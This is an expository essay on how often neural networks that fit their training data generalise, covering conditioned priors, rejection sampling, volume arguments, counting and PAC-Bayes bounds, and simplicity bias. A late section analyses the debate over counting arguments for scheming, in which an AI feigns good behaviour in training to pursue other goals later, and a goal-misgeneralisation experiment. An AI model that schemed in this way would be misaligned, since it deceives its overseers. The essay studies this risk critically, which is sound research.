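# Do neural networks that fit their training data typically generalise? Conditioning random networks on low training loss

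## The question, and how the probability is defined

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest design, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of further weights (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The number of units in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. If the network classifies photographs, the last layer gives one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

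Training starts with random weights, each drawn from a fixed distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform, whose spread sets the typical size of the weights (the weight scale). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the training loss on a collection of labelled examples, the training set. The training loss is close to zero when the network confidently gives the training examples their correct labels. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

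The training error is the share of training examples that the network labels wrongly, but users care about the error on new examples. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the standard framework to philosophers. In this framework, training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and a classifier's true risk is its probability of mislabelling a new draw. Researchers estimate that risk by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples held out of training. A network generalises if it also does well on the held-out examples.

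Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Many different weight settings, called interpolators, then fit the training set perfectly. A perfect fit is by itself weak evidence about test error. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 269,722 weights and a linear model of comparable size on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The linear model's inputs were pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. Both models fitted the training set perfectly, but the network labelled 92% of the test images correctly and the linear model 49%.

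The question here concerns a single network, whereas that comparison is between two kinds of model. Among all the weight settings that fit the network's training data, how common are those that fail on new data?

### Bad interpolators exist

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave strong reason to think that a network can fit real data and still generalise badly. They trained a version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, on CIFAR-10 without the usual aids to generalisation. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, keeping the same network, optimiser and settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network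 with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any labelling of *n* points in *d* dimensions.

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the available functions are too inflexible to match arbitrary labels. The random-label result shows that this class of functions is too rich for the guarantee to apply. It does not refute the theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, but the 85.75% needs another explanation.

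A network that has memorised random labels gets the original training labels wrong, so the random-label experiment does not exhibit a bad solution to the original problem. But a network flexible enough to fit any labelling of a large sample can fit correct labels on one part of it and incorrect labels on the rest. Huang and colleagues trained a network to do this using a "poisoned" loss, with one term that rewards correct answers on the training set and another that rewards wrong answers on a separate poison set from the same distribution. On a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training gave 28.2%. Both networks had the same architecture and initial weights, and both reached 100% training accuracy.

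On a toy problem with points in the plane, the same researchers also found badly generalising solutions close to the path that ordinary training takes. They took the weights from an ordinary SGD run after every tenth pass through the data and started the poisoned optimiser from each, and it found such a solution close to every starting point.

These results show that networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly, but not how often this happens. The difference matters even for linear classifiers, which label an input by the sign of a weighted sum. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) built linear interpolators, which fit the training data exactly, with a test error of nearly 1, but most of the interpolators they sampled at random did well. The probability of getting a bad one by chance depends on the distribution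 over weights, so it is undefined until a distribution is chosen.

### The conditional probability

Call that distribution the prior, since it is fixed before any data come in. The natural candidate is the distribution from which training takes its initial weights. Write *W* for a random draw of all the weights. For a test-error level ε and a training-loss threshold τ, the quantity of interest is

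$$
P\big(\text{test error}(W) > \varepsilon \,\big|\, \text{training loss}(W) \le \tau\big) = \frac{P\big(\text{test error}(W) > \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ \text{training loss}(W) \le \tau\big)}{P\big(\text{training loss}(W) \le \tau\big)} .
$$

Suppose that 200 out of a billion random draws fit the training data, and that 30 of those 200 have a test error above ε. The estimated probability that a network that fits has a test error above ε is then 30/200, or 15%, and the draws that don't fit don't affect it. The probability of fitting and the probability of both fitting and having a test error above ε may both be tiny, but their ratio can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The rarity of good networks among all random networks therefore doesn't show whether networks that fit typically generalise.

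We restrict the prior to the weight settings that fit the training data and rescale it so that the total probability is one. The result is the conditioned prior, which many papers call the posterior. We use "the volume of a set of weight settings" to mean the set's probability under a stated distribution.

There is a procedure, hopeless in practice for anything but small problems, whose output has exactly this distribution. It draws weights from the prior, checks whether they fit, throws them away if they do not, and stops at the first draw that does. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used it as an optimiser, under the name guess-and-check. To see why it samples from the conditioned prior, let *F* be the event that a draw fits, with probability *p* > 0, and let *B* be any other property, such as high test error. The procedure stops at draw *t* with a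 network that has property *B* if the first *t* − 1 draws fail to fit and draw *t* both fits and has *B*. The draws are independent, so this has probability (1 − *p*)^(*t*−1) · P(*B* and *F*). Summing over all *t* gives

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{t-1}\, P(B \text{ and } F) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } F)}{p} = P(B \mid F).
$$

Guess and Check is rejection sampling, so each run gives one draw from the conditioned prior and takes 1/*p* guesses on average. To give a sense of the size of *p*, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses as a baseline a function that labels every input by a coin flip. With two classes, this function fits *n* examples with probability 2^(−*n*), which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples. A random network may be more or less likely to fit than this baseline, depending on the labels. Many random networks give nearly every input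 the same label, which makes a fit less likely when the training set contains both classes.

Guess and Check's only bias among interpolators comes from the prior. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call the version with uniformly distributed weights the "dumbest possible" rule, and they study it because, if it generalises, a clever optimiser cannot be the reason. The rule may still be heavily biased towards some functions, since different weight settings can compute the same function, and some functions are computed by far more settings than others. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) centre their analysis on this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. The prior probability of a function *h* is the total probability of all the weights that compute it, so a uniform distribution over weights can be very uneven over functions.

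### What the definition leaves open

The formula looks complete, but two researchers can both use it and measure different things.

Studies may differ most obviously in their choice of prior. Plain geometric volume can't replace the prior, because there is no uniform distribution over all real-valued weight vectors. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next layer by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that this symmetry makes the ordinary volume of a set of good solutions infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found infinite volumes in practice, because some pixels in a set of digit images were never used and the weights attached to them could take any value without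 affecting the outputs. Comparing infinite volumes is meaningless, but the initialisation distribution avoids this problem by giving every region a finite probability.

Researchers have used several distributions for the random weights. Madhow and Wang draw each weight uniformly from an interval [−*M*, *M*]. Buzaglo and colleagues mostly let each weight take one of finitely many values, as it does in a computer. Gaussian priors are also common. A theorem or measurement for one distribution may not hold for the others.

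The threshold τ is also a problem because the loss depends on the scale of the weights. With two classes, let *m* be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The usual cross-entropy loss on an example is then log(1 + e^(−*m*)). Suppose a bias-free ReLU network makes no training errors and has *m* = 0.1 on some example, which gives a loss of about 0.64. Multiplying the last layer by 50 raises *m* to 5 and lowers the loss to about 0.007 without changing the predicted label of any input. Peleg and Hein observe that scaling up any one layer without limit drives the loss of such a network to zero, so the raw loss cannot rank networks that already make no errors.

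Conditioning the prior on zero training error can therefore give a different distribution from conditioning it on training loss below τ. Under the zero-error condition, the scale of each layer's weights does not affect which labellings Guess and Check returns for these networks, though it strongly affects what SGD does. Under a loss threshold the scale matters, because when the prior favours small weights, many networks that label every training example correctly are rejected for not being confident enough. A low enough loss does guarantee zero error. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so if the average loss over *n* training examples is below (log 2)/*n*, the network classifies all of them correctly.

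When the labels are real numbers, the definition of fitting needs a tolerance, because a continuous prior typically gives probability zero to an exact fit. Madhow and Wang count a network as an interpolator if every output on the training set is within τ of its label, and suggest thinking of τ as numerical precision, for instance 10^(−6). They measure failure to generalise by the probability that the output on a new input differs from the true value by more than τ. Fan and colleagues, who study the size of low-loss regions, use a loss threshold of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for modular arithmetic. They call the choice arbitrary and report that their results are not very sensitive to it.

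Whether a setting of the weights counts as good also depends on the test distribution, which determines the new inputs and their correct labels. Neither the weights nor the training set specifies this distribution. Most experiments use the usual assumption that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, the same interpolators may have quite different errors.

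Finally, one can define the probability for a fixed training set or average it over training sets. If the probability of a bad outcome is 1% when both the training set and the interpolator are random, this could mean that 1% of interpolators are bad for every training set, or that all interpolators are bad for one training set in a hundred and none are bad for the rest. Buzaglo and colleagues bound the joint probability, then use Markov's inequality to bound the share of bad interpolators for a single training set. If the joint probability is at most δ², the share of bad interpolators reaches δ on at most a fraction δ of training sets. For example, if the joint probability is one in 10,000, then for at least 99% of training sets, fewer than 1% of interpolators are bad.

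Peleg and Hein report the mean test error of networks that fit the training data. A mean of 10% could describe a population in which every network errs on a tenth of inputs, or one in which a tenth of the networks are always wrong and the rest are always right. An interpolator has a typical test error only if almost all interpolators have errors close to the same value. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, prove this for linear classifiers under two models of the data: with high probability over the training set, all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators have nearly the same test error.

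### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Given the conditioned prior, one can ask whether a typical interpolator has low test error, whether its test error is as low as that of the networks SGD finds, and whether SGD itself behaves like sampling from the conditioned prior. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another.

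If SGD did sample from the conditioned prior, its networks would have the same distribution of test errors as random interpolators. Matching test errors would not prove that SGD samples this way, because two procedures can have equal test error and still make mistakes on different inputs or learn different kinds of function. A typical interpolator can also be good without being the best available. Chen and El Alaoui find that gradient descent does better than the typical linear interpolator over a large range of their settings, and that interpolators as good as the ones it reaches are exceedingly rare. When a training method reaches better solutions than chance would, although nothing explicitly directs it to them, researchers credit its implicit bias.

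Chiang and colleagues report that optimisers without gradients, such as Guess and Check, reach test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets. They conclude that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. Peleg and Hein dispute this and attribute the comparable accuracy to badly scaled initial weights for SGD. Both findings concern performance relative to SGD, so neither would show that typical interpolators generalise badly in absolute terms.

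Scherlis and Belrose separate a strong and a weaker version of the claim that SGD samples from the conditioned prior. The strong version is that training draws weights with probability density proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−*L*(θ)), where ρ is the prior density and *L* the loss. This is a softened version of conditioning on low loss, in which the prior density is scaled down gradually as the loss rises. They think it is probably false for real networks, and they show that popular optimisers violate it within a single low-loss region that is steeper in some directions than in others. The weaker version, which they find reasonable, is that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability, however training samples within the region.

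### The volume hypothesis

The best-known answer to the question of typicality is the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have much greater volume than those that do not. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) define volume as this report does, as probability under a prior conditioned on fitting the training data. For that prior, the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that Guess and Check generalises well. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) endorses a strong form of the hypothesis, that settings that overfit exist but are "vastly outnumbered in volume" by settings that fit and generalise. He infers that generalisation does not need the implicit bias of stochastic training.

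Other authors use the name "volume hypothesis" for a claim about geometry. Huang and colleagues argued that good solutions sit in wide basins of the loss and bad ones in narrow basins, and that small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when there are hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Fan and colleagues define the volume of a solution as the size of the low-training-loss region around it, and state the volume hypothesis as a bias of gradient descent towards solutions with large volumes. This definition doesn't involve test error, so they need a separate premise to reach a conclusion about generalisation. That premise is the flat minima hypothesis, which says that solutions that tolerate changes to their weights also do better on new data. They report cases where it fails and solutions with smaller basins generalise better.

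The definitions also differ in whether they measure a single basin or add up the volume of all of them. Suppose one basin has volume 100 and its networks have a test error of 30%, while a thousand separate basins each have volume 1 and their networks have a test error of 5%. The largest basin generalises worst, but a random interpolator has a 10 in 11 chance of being in one of the smaller basins. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Because of it, measuring the basin around one trained network, however accurately, does not show how well a typical interpolator generalises.

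*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) adopts the definition by test error but objects to using it to explain generalisation. As a foundation, the paper argues, volume is "either tautological or ill-defined", because generalising well is not a property of the training set. For example, a network might have a test error of 5% on a two-class problem. If the training labels stay the same but the correct label of every other input is reversed, the test error becomes 95%. The network, the prior, the set of interpolators and the volume of every region are unchanged, so the prior and the training set alone cannot determine which task is the real one. "The volume of good solutions" therefore has no definite meaning until the test distribution is specified. Once it is, saying that random interpolators generalise because most of the volume generalises is a tautology.

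The objection is right that volume does not explain why Guess and Check works, but the volume hypothesis still has content. For a given prior, training set and test distribution, most of the volume may or may not generalise, and it plainly would not generalise on the reversed task if it did on the original. Explaining the success of SGD by volume is also not circular, provided there is independent evidence that SGD reaches regions roughly in proportion to their volume.

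Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. This is a property of the network and its prior, so one can study it before choosing a task. But simplicity bias alone cannot fully explain generalisation either. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that how simple an individual function is depends on the language chosen to describe it, and they say they know of no theorem leading from such simplicity to good generalisation. A preference for simple functions helps if the true labelling is simple in the same sense, but it would make generalisation worse in the reversed task above. An explanation therefore needs facts about both the prior and the task.

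Pakman and colleagues fix a test set and consider networks whose *N* weights are each +1 or −1. They define *g*(*A*, *Q*), which physicists call a density of states, as the number of weight settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. Its sum over all *A* and *Q* is 2^*N*. When *A* is at its maximum, the value of *Q* at which *g* peaks is the test accuracy of the typical interpolator, if the peak is sharp, and can be compared with the accuracy that SGD reaches. Among the weight settings with maximum *A*, the fraction with *Q* below 1 − ε is the conditional probability defined earlier, under a uniform prior and with the test set used in place of the test distribution.

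## What fitting n examples implies for any prior

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) sorted networks with binary weights by how well they generalise before Pakman and colleagues did. In *Exhaustive Learning*, they explored a whole ensemble of these networks on a simple Boolean problem and calculated the average accuracy on new inputs after a given number of training examples. They showed that this learning curve depends only on how accuracy is distributed across the ensemble before training. Predicting how random interpolators do on average therefore requires only the prior mass at each level of error.

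### How examples reweight the prior

If a network with fixed weights mislabels a new input with probability *e*, it labels a random training example correctly with probability 1 − *e*. Because the examples are drawn independently, it fits all *n* of them with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues build a theory of learning curves on this probability in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*.

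Write ρ(*e*) for the prior mass of all weight settings with error *e*. Averaged over training sets, a mass of ρ(*e*)(1 − *e*)^*n* survives. Rescaling the surviving masses so that they add up to one gives the reweighting rule:

$$
\rho_n(e) = \frac{\rho(e)\,(1-e)^n}{\sum_{e'} \rho(e')\,(1-e')^n} .
$$

Suppose that nearly all the prior mass belongs to networks with 50% error, 10^(−4) of it to networks with 10% error, and 10^(−6) to networks with 1% error. The rule then gives these figures:

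| Examples fitted | Share at 50% error | Share at 10% error | Share at 1% error | Mean error | Average probability of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 96.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 49% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 7% | 87% | 6% | 12% | 1 in 72,000 |
| 60 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 3% | 1 in 1.4 million |

The mean error hardly changes over the first ten examples, then falls by three quarters over the next ten. Each example multiplies the mass at 10% error, relative to the mass at 50%, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so 16 examples are enough to offset the initial factor of 10,000. The mass at 1% error grows relative to the mass at 10% by a factor of only 1.1 per example, so offsetting a factor of 100 takes 49 examples.

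Physicists who studied learning curves found sudden drops of this kind and called them phase transitions. Haussler and colleagues explain them as a trade-off between two logarithms, the log of the number of functions with a given error and the log of the probability that such a function fits all *n* examples. As *n* grows, the second counts for more, and the error at which their sum is largest can jump.

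Other priors give smoother curves. If the prior density of errors between 0 and 1 is *k e*^(*k*−1), the rule gives a mean error of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1), which falls roughly as 1/*n* once *n* is much larger than *k*. A large *k* makes low errors very rare under the prior. With *k* = 100, the mean error takes about 1,900 examples to reach 5%. If the prior instead puts some mass on the true labelling function and none on functions with errors between zero and some *e*₁, the prior mass of wrong functions that still fit the data shrinks at least as fast as (1 − *e*₁)^*n*, and the mean error eventually falls exponentially.

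Worst-case learning theory cannot distinguish these cases because it gives only an upper bound on the error. Cohn and Tesauro mention an experiment by Ahmad and Tesauro (1988) in which the average error fell exponentially with the number of examples, while the worst-case bound fell only as 1/*n*. They present theories like that of Schwartz and colleagues as a way to calculate the expected error itself.

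### Why one training set can differ from the average

The rule divides one average by another, which is not the same as averaging the conditioned prior over training sets. The two can differ greatly when a few functions hold most of the prior mass on good functions, because each training set either keeps all of a function's mass or removes all of it.

In the example above, suppose that one function holds all the mass at 1% error, another holds all the mass at 10%, and the mass at 50% is spread over so many functions that about 2^(−60) of it survives any 60 examples. The function with 10% error then survives one training set in 560. The function with 1% error survives 55% of training sets, and on those it makes up nearly the whole conditioned prior. On most of the other 45%, only networks with 50% error are left. The mean error of a random interpolator, averaged over training sets, is about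 23%, while the rule gives 3%.

The 3% is correct for a different procedure, which draws a new training set with every guess. That procedure succeeds mostly on training sets that are easy to fit, which here are the ones that a good function fits. Guess and Check has to keep guessing on the training set it was given, even if that set is hard to fit.

The rule is safer when the mass at each error level is spread over many functions that make mistakes on different inputs, because the share that fits the training data then varies less from one training set to the next. As Haussler and colleagues note, functions that differ on few inputs tend to fit or fail to fit the same training sets, so having many functions is not enough.

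### The counting bound

In the bad 45% of training sets, no good function remained. This cannot happen if the prior gives positive mass *p* to the true labelling function, because that function fits every correctly labelled training set. The mass *p* also gives a bound that holds for individual training sets.

Consider the weight settings with error above ε. Their total prior mass is at most one, and each survives *n* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*n*, so their surviving mass is at most (1 − ε)^*n* on average over training sets. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds this average by a factor of 1/δ or more on at most a fraction δ of training sets. On the rest, dividing by the probability of fitting, which is at least *p*, gives

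$$
P\big(\text{error}(W) > \varepsilon \,\big|\, W \text{ fits the training set}\big) \;\le\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\delta\, p} .
$$

Since (1 − ε)^*n* is at most e^(−ε*n*), the share of bad interpolators is below a chosen level η as soon as

$$
n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon} .
$$

For example, suppose *p* is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), and we want that, on 99% of training sets, fewer than 1% of interpolators have an error above 5%. About 1,570 examples are enough. Halving *p* adds only 14 examples, because this number grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Guess and Check could still need 10^30 guesses to find a fit, so a task may need little data but still be impossible to solve this way in practice.

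Buzaglo and colleagues reach a bound of the same form by counting guesses. Guess and Check could draw its whole sequence of random networks before seeing any data. It must stop by the time the true function turns up, which takes 1/*p* guesses on average. In effect it chooses from a list of about 1/*p* functions fixed in advance, and the classical theory requires about ln(1/*p*)/ε examples for a list of that length. The stopping point depends on the data, but a crude limit on it is good enough, because the number of examples depends only on the logarithm of the list's length. Pakman and colleagues add that Berchenko (2024) analysed the same procedure as a "naive algorithm".

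The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The classical version for a finite class of functions, which Haussler and colleagues call the cardinality bound, treats all functions equally. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits *n* examples has an error of at most ln(*size of class*/δ)/*n*. This covers the worst interpolator as well as the typical one, but it is useless for large networks. Huang and colleagues' image network has 269,722 weights of 32 bits each and 50,000 training examples, so the logarithm of the number of weight settings is about 6 million and the bound limits the error to 120, although no error can exceed 1. With the same amount of data, the counting bound for random interpolators would limit nearly all of them to 5% error even if the target mass were only 10^(−1000).

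The derivation assumes that some setting of the weights computes the true labels exactly, and that the labels contain no mistakes. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their version to a target that makes some errors, using a variant of Guess and Check that stops once the training error is below a threshold. The bound is only an upper limit on the number of examples needed. Random interpolators can generalise well with far fewer if the exact target has tiny mass but functions very close to it have a great deal.

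### The same limit from the probability of fitting

The probability that a random network fits the training set, *P*(fit), accounts for those nearly correct functions. It is also directly connected to PAC-Bayes theory, a family of bounds on the average error of networks drawn from a distribution that may depend on the data. The bounds loosen as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the prior grows. This divergence is the average, under the data-dependent distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its density to the prior's.

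For the conditioned prior this is easy to calculate. Its density at every interpolator is the prior density times 1/*P*(fit), so the logarithm of the ratio is always the same, and

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\text{conditioned prior} \,\|\, \text{prior}) = \ln\frac{1}{P(\text{fit})} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{p} .
$$

With zero training error, a standard PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error to roughly this divergence divided by *n*, plus smaller terms. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that it therefore requires about as many examples as their own bound. Theirs is stronger in one respect, because it directly limits the share of bad interpolators. Deriving a limit on that share from the average error, again by Markov's inequality, gives a looser result.

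Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, use a more general PAC-Bayes bound, which divides the divergence by √*n*. They point out that the conditioned prior minimises this bound among all distributions over interpolators. But if *P*(fit) were 2^(−100), the divergence would be about 69, and the bound on an error rate would stay above 100% until there were more than 4,800 examples.

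*P*(fit) is also informative about generalisation because, among the networks that fit the first *n* examples, the share that also labels the next one correctly is *P*(fit *n* + 1)/*P*(fit *n*). If *P*(fit) falls slowly as examples are added, most networks that fit the earlier examples also label the new ones correctly. This happens in the last column of the table, where adding 10 examples to the first 10 lowers the average probability of fitting by a factor of 73, but adding another 40 lowers it by a factor of only 19.

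This gives a limit on the total number of mistakes. Let *e*ᵢ be the share of networks fitting the first *i* − 1 examples that mislabel example *i*. Multiplying the ratios together gives

$$
\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-e_i) = P(\text{fit } n) \ge p, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \le \ln\frac{1}{p} .
$$

Someone who draws a fresh random interpolator of all past examples before each prediction can therefore expect at most ln(1/*p*) mistakes, however long the sequence. For a target mass of 2^(−100), this bound is about 69. It holds for any sequence of correctly labelled inputs, but it does not restrict when the mistakes occur, so many may come at once if the inputs suddenly change.

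### When fitting carries no information

Suppose there are *M* possible inputs and two labels, and the prior gives equal probability to each of the 2^*M* labelling functions. *P*(fit) then falls as fast as it would for coin flips. After *n* different training examples, 2^(*M*−*n*) functions still fit. For any input outside the training set, half of these functions give each label, so a random interpolator is wrong about that input with probability 50%, whatever the true labels are and however many inputs the training set contains. With a million unseen inputs, almost every function that fits has an error between 49.8% and 50.2% on them.

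This is the core of the no-free-lunch argument associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert. He made an assumption about the true labelling instead of the learner. If every labelling of the inputs is equally likely to be the true one, no learning rule does better than guessing on inputs it has not seen.

The counting bound still holds in this case but is useless. The target's prior mass *p* is 2^(−*M*), so ln(1/*p*) is about 0.69*M*, and for any ε below 0.69 the bound requires more examples than there are inputs. Fitting the data can therefore be strong evidence of generalisation or no evidence at all, depending on how much prior mass lies on functions close to the truth. Random weights generally don't produce a uniform prior because they are biased towards simple functions, and when a smaller network generates the labels, one can prove lower limits on *p*.

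### The dispute over counting arguments

In 2024 the same reasoning became the subject of a dispute about AI risk. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had written a report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. He discusses the argument that a schemer can have almost any goal and still score well in training, whereas a system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are in a sense "more" schemers, so one should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, in which there seem to be many ways of ending up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason why training would avoid it.

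Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parallel argument that training should produce networks that overfit. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are "more" overfitting networks. But trained networks usually generalise, so Belrose and Pope conclude that arguments of this form are unsound.

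In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions agree with the training set. The share of these with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. Treating that share as a probability again assumes a uniform prior over functions, with 19,999 labels instead of two. Under that prior, the network should fail, but it generalised.

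Belrose and Pope reject the step from "there are more networks of this kind" to "a network of this kind is more likely". They trace it to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any. But these probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For instance, treating all orientations of a falling die as equally likely resting positions would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect scheming, and they put the probability that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

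Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the mistake in the overfitting argument comes earlier, in counting functions. In his example, a learner has seen some points that lie on a line. A great many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra material that has no effect, even though the line is only one function and countless others fit the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long, that 50 bits are enough to specify the line, and that storing the points takes 400. Then 2^950 programs compute the line and at most 2^600 memorise the points, even counting every possible behaviour elsewhere, so the programs that generalise far outnumber those that memorise.

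So Hubinger accepts the inference from "more ways" to "more likely", provided that one counts implementations, but rejects the premise that there are more ways to overfit. Belrose replied that the argument for scheming is most naturally read as counting functions, and that training adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the network's actual weights, but that nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively.

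For Guess and Check, Hubinger is right that "more" implies "more likely" if "more" means more prior mass. Belrose and Pope are also right that counting functions or goals does not measure that mass. Their overfitting example shows that one way of counting fails, which is not enough to discredit every counting argument. But Hubinger's reply does not establish the argument for scheming, because it does not estimate how much prior mass schemers have. Even with an estimate, the argument would need some evidence that SGD finds networks roughly in proportion to their prior mass.

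A follow-up from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 for two random endpoints, 1/2 for a random point along a radius, and 1/4 for a random midpoint inside the circle. The essay concludes that "random" has no meaning without a sampling process, although its author accepts that counting can give some evidence. An initialisation distribution is a sampling process, so the paradox does not affect the conditional probability for a specified network. It does affect arguments that count goals, because nobody has specified a distribution from which training draws them.

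Even with the right prior, the counting bound would give little information about scheming, because it covers only inputs from the training distribution. The target mass, as Buzaglo and colleagues define it, includes every network that agrees with the true labels with probability one on that distribution. Two such networks may behave quite differently on other inputs. Both fit every possible training set, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value however many examples there are. Belrose and Pope cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test set looks fairly different. That finding is evidence about the distribution shifts Miller and colleagues tested, and it does not follow from the bound.

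A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the system learned to go right even when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. The reweighting rule helps explain roughly why so few could be enough, although this system learned by reinforcement, not random sampling. While the coin stays at the right, a policy of going right makes no errors and loses no prior mass. If the policy fails in 2% of episodes, then after 500 episodes it keeps 0.98^500 of its prior mass, or about one part in 24,000.

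## What untrained networks compute, and how depth and weight scale change it

For small networks, researchers can estimate the prior probability of the true labelling function, and of functions close to it, by drawing random weights many times and recording which function each network computes.

### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from each weight setting to the function it computes. Two networks count as computing the same function if they give the same label to every input under study. A prior over weights induces a prior over functions, in which *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute *f*. Conditioning on zero training error removes the functions that mislabel any training input and leaves the relative probabilities of the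 others unchanged.

The prior over functions can be calculated exactly for a perceptron with two binary inputs *a* and *b*, which outputs 1 if *xa* + *yb* + *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, so a uniform prior would give each 3/48. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an essay about this line of research, calculated some of the probabilities when *x*, *y* and *z* are uniform on [−*M*, *M*]. For any *M*, the function that always outputs 1 has probability 13/48, OR has 2/48 and AND has 1/48. By symmetry, the function that always outputs 0 also has probability 13/48, so the two constant functions make up more than half of the prior. Exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, has probability zero because no choice of weights computes it.

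We can use these shares to work out how Guess and Check generalises. Suppose the training inputs are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the only new input is (1,1). We keep the network, prior and training inputs fixed and change only the true function. If it is OR, the training labels are 0, 1 and 1. Only OR and XOR fit them, and XOR has probability 0, so every random interpolator labels the new input correctly. If the true function is AND, the training labels are all 0. AND and the constant 0 both fit, but the constant 0 is 13 times as likely, so a random interpolator is wrong with probability 13/14. If the true function is XOR, the training labels are the same as for OR, so every random interpolator is wrong.

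### Simplicity bias on Boolean inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and they checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They drew the weights between ten million and ten billion times, from Gaussian and uniform distributions at several scales, and counted how often each function came up.

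Under a uniform prior over functions, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The random networks instead produced some functions again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

$$
P(\text{function of rank } r) \approx \frac{1}{r \,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r} .
$$

By this formula, the most common function makes up about 1.1% of all draws. The choice of weight distribution had very little effect on the curve.

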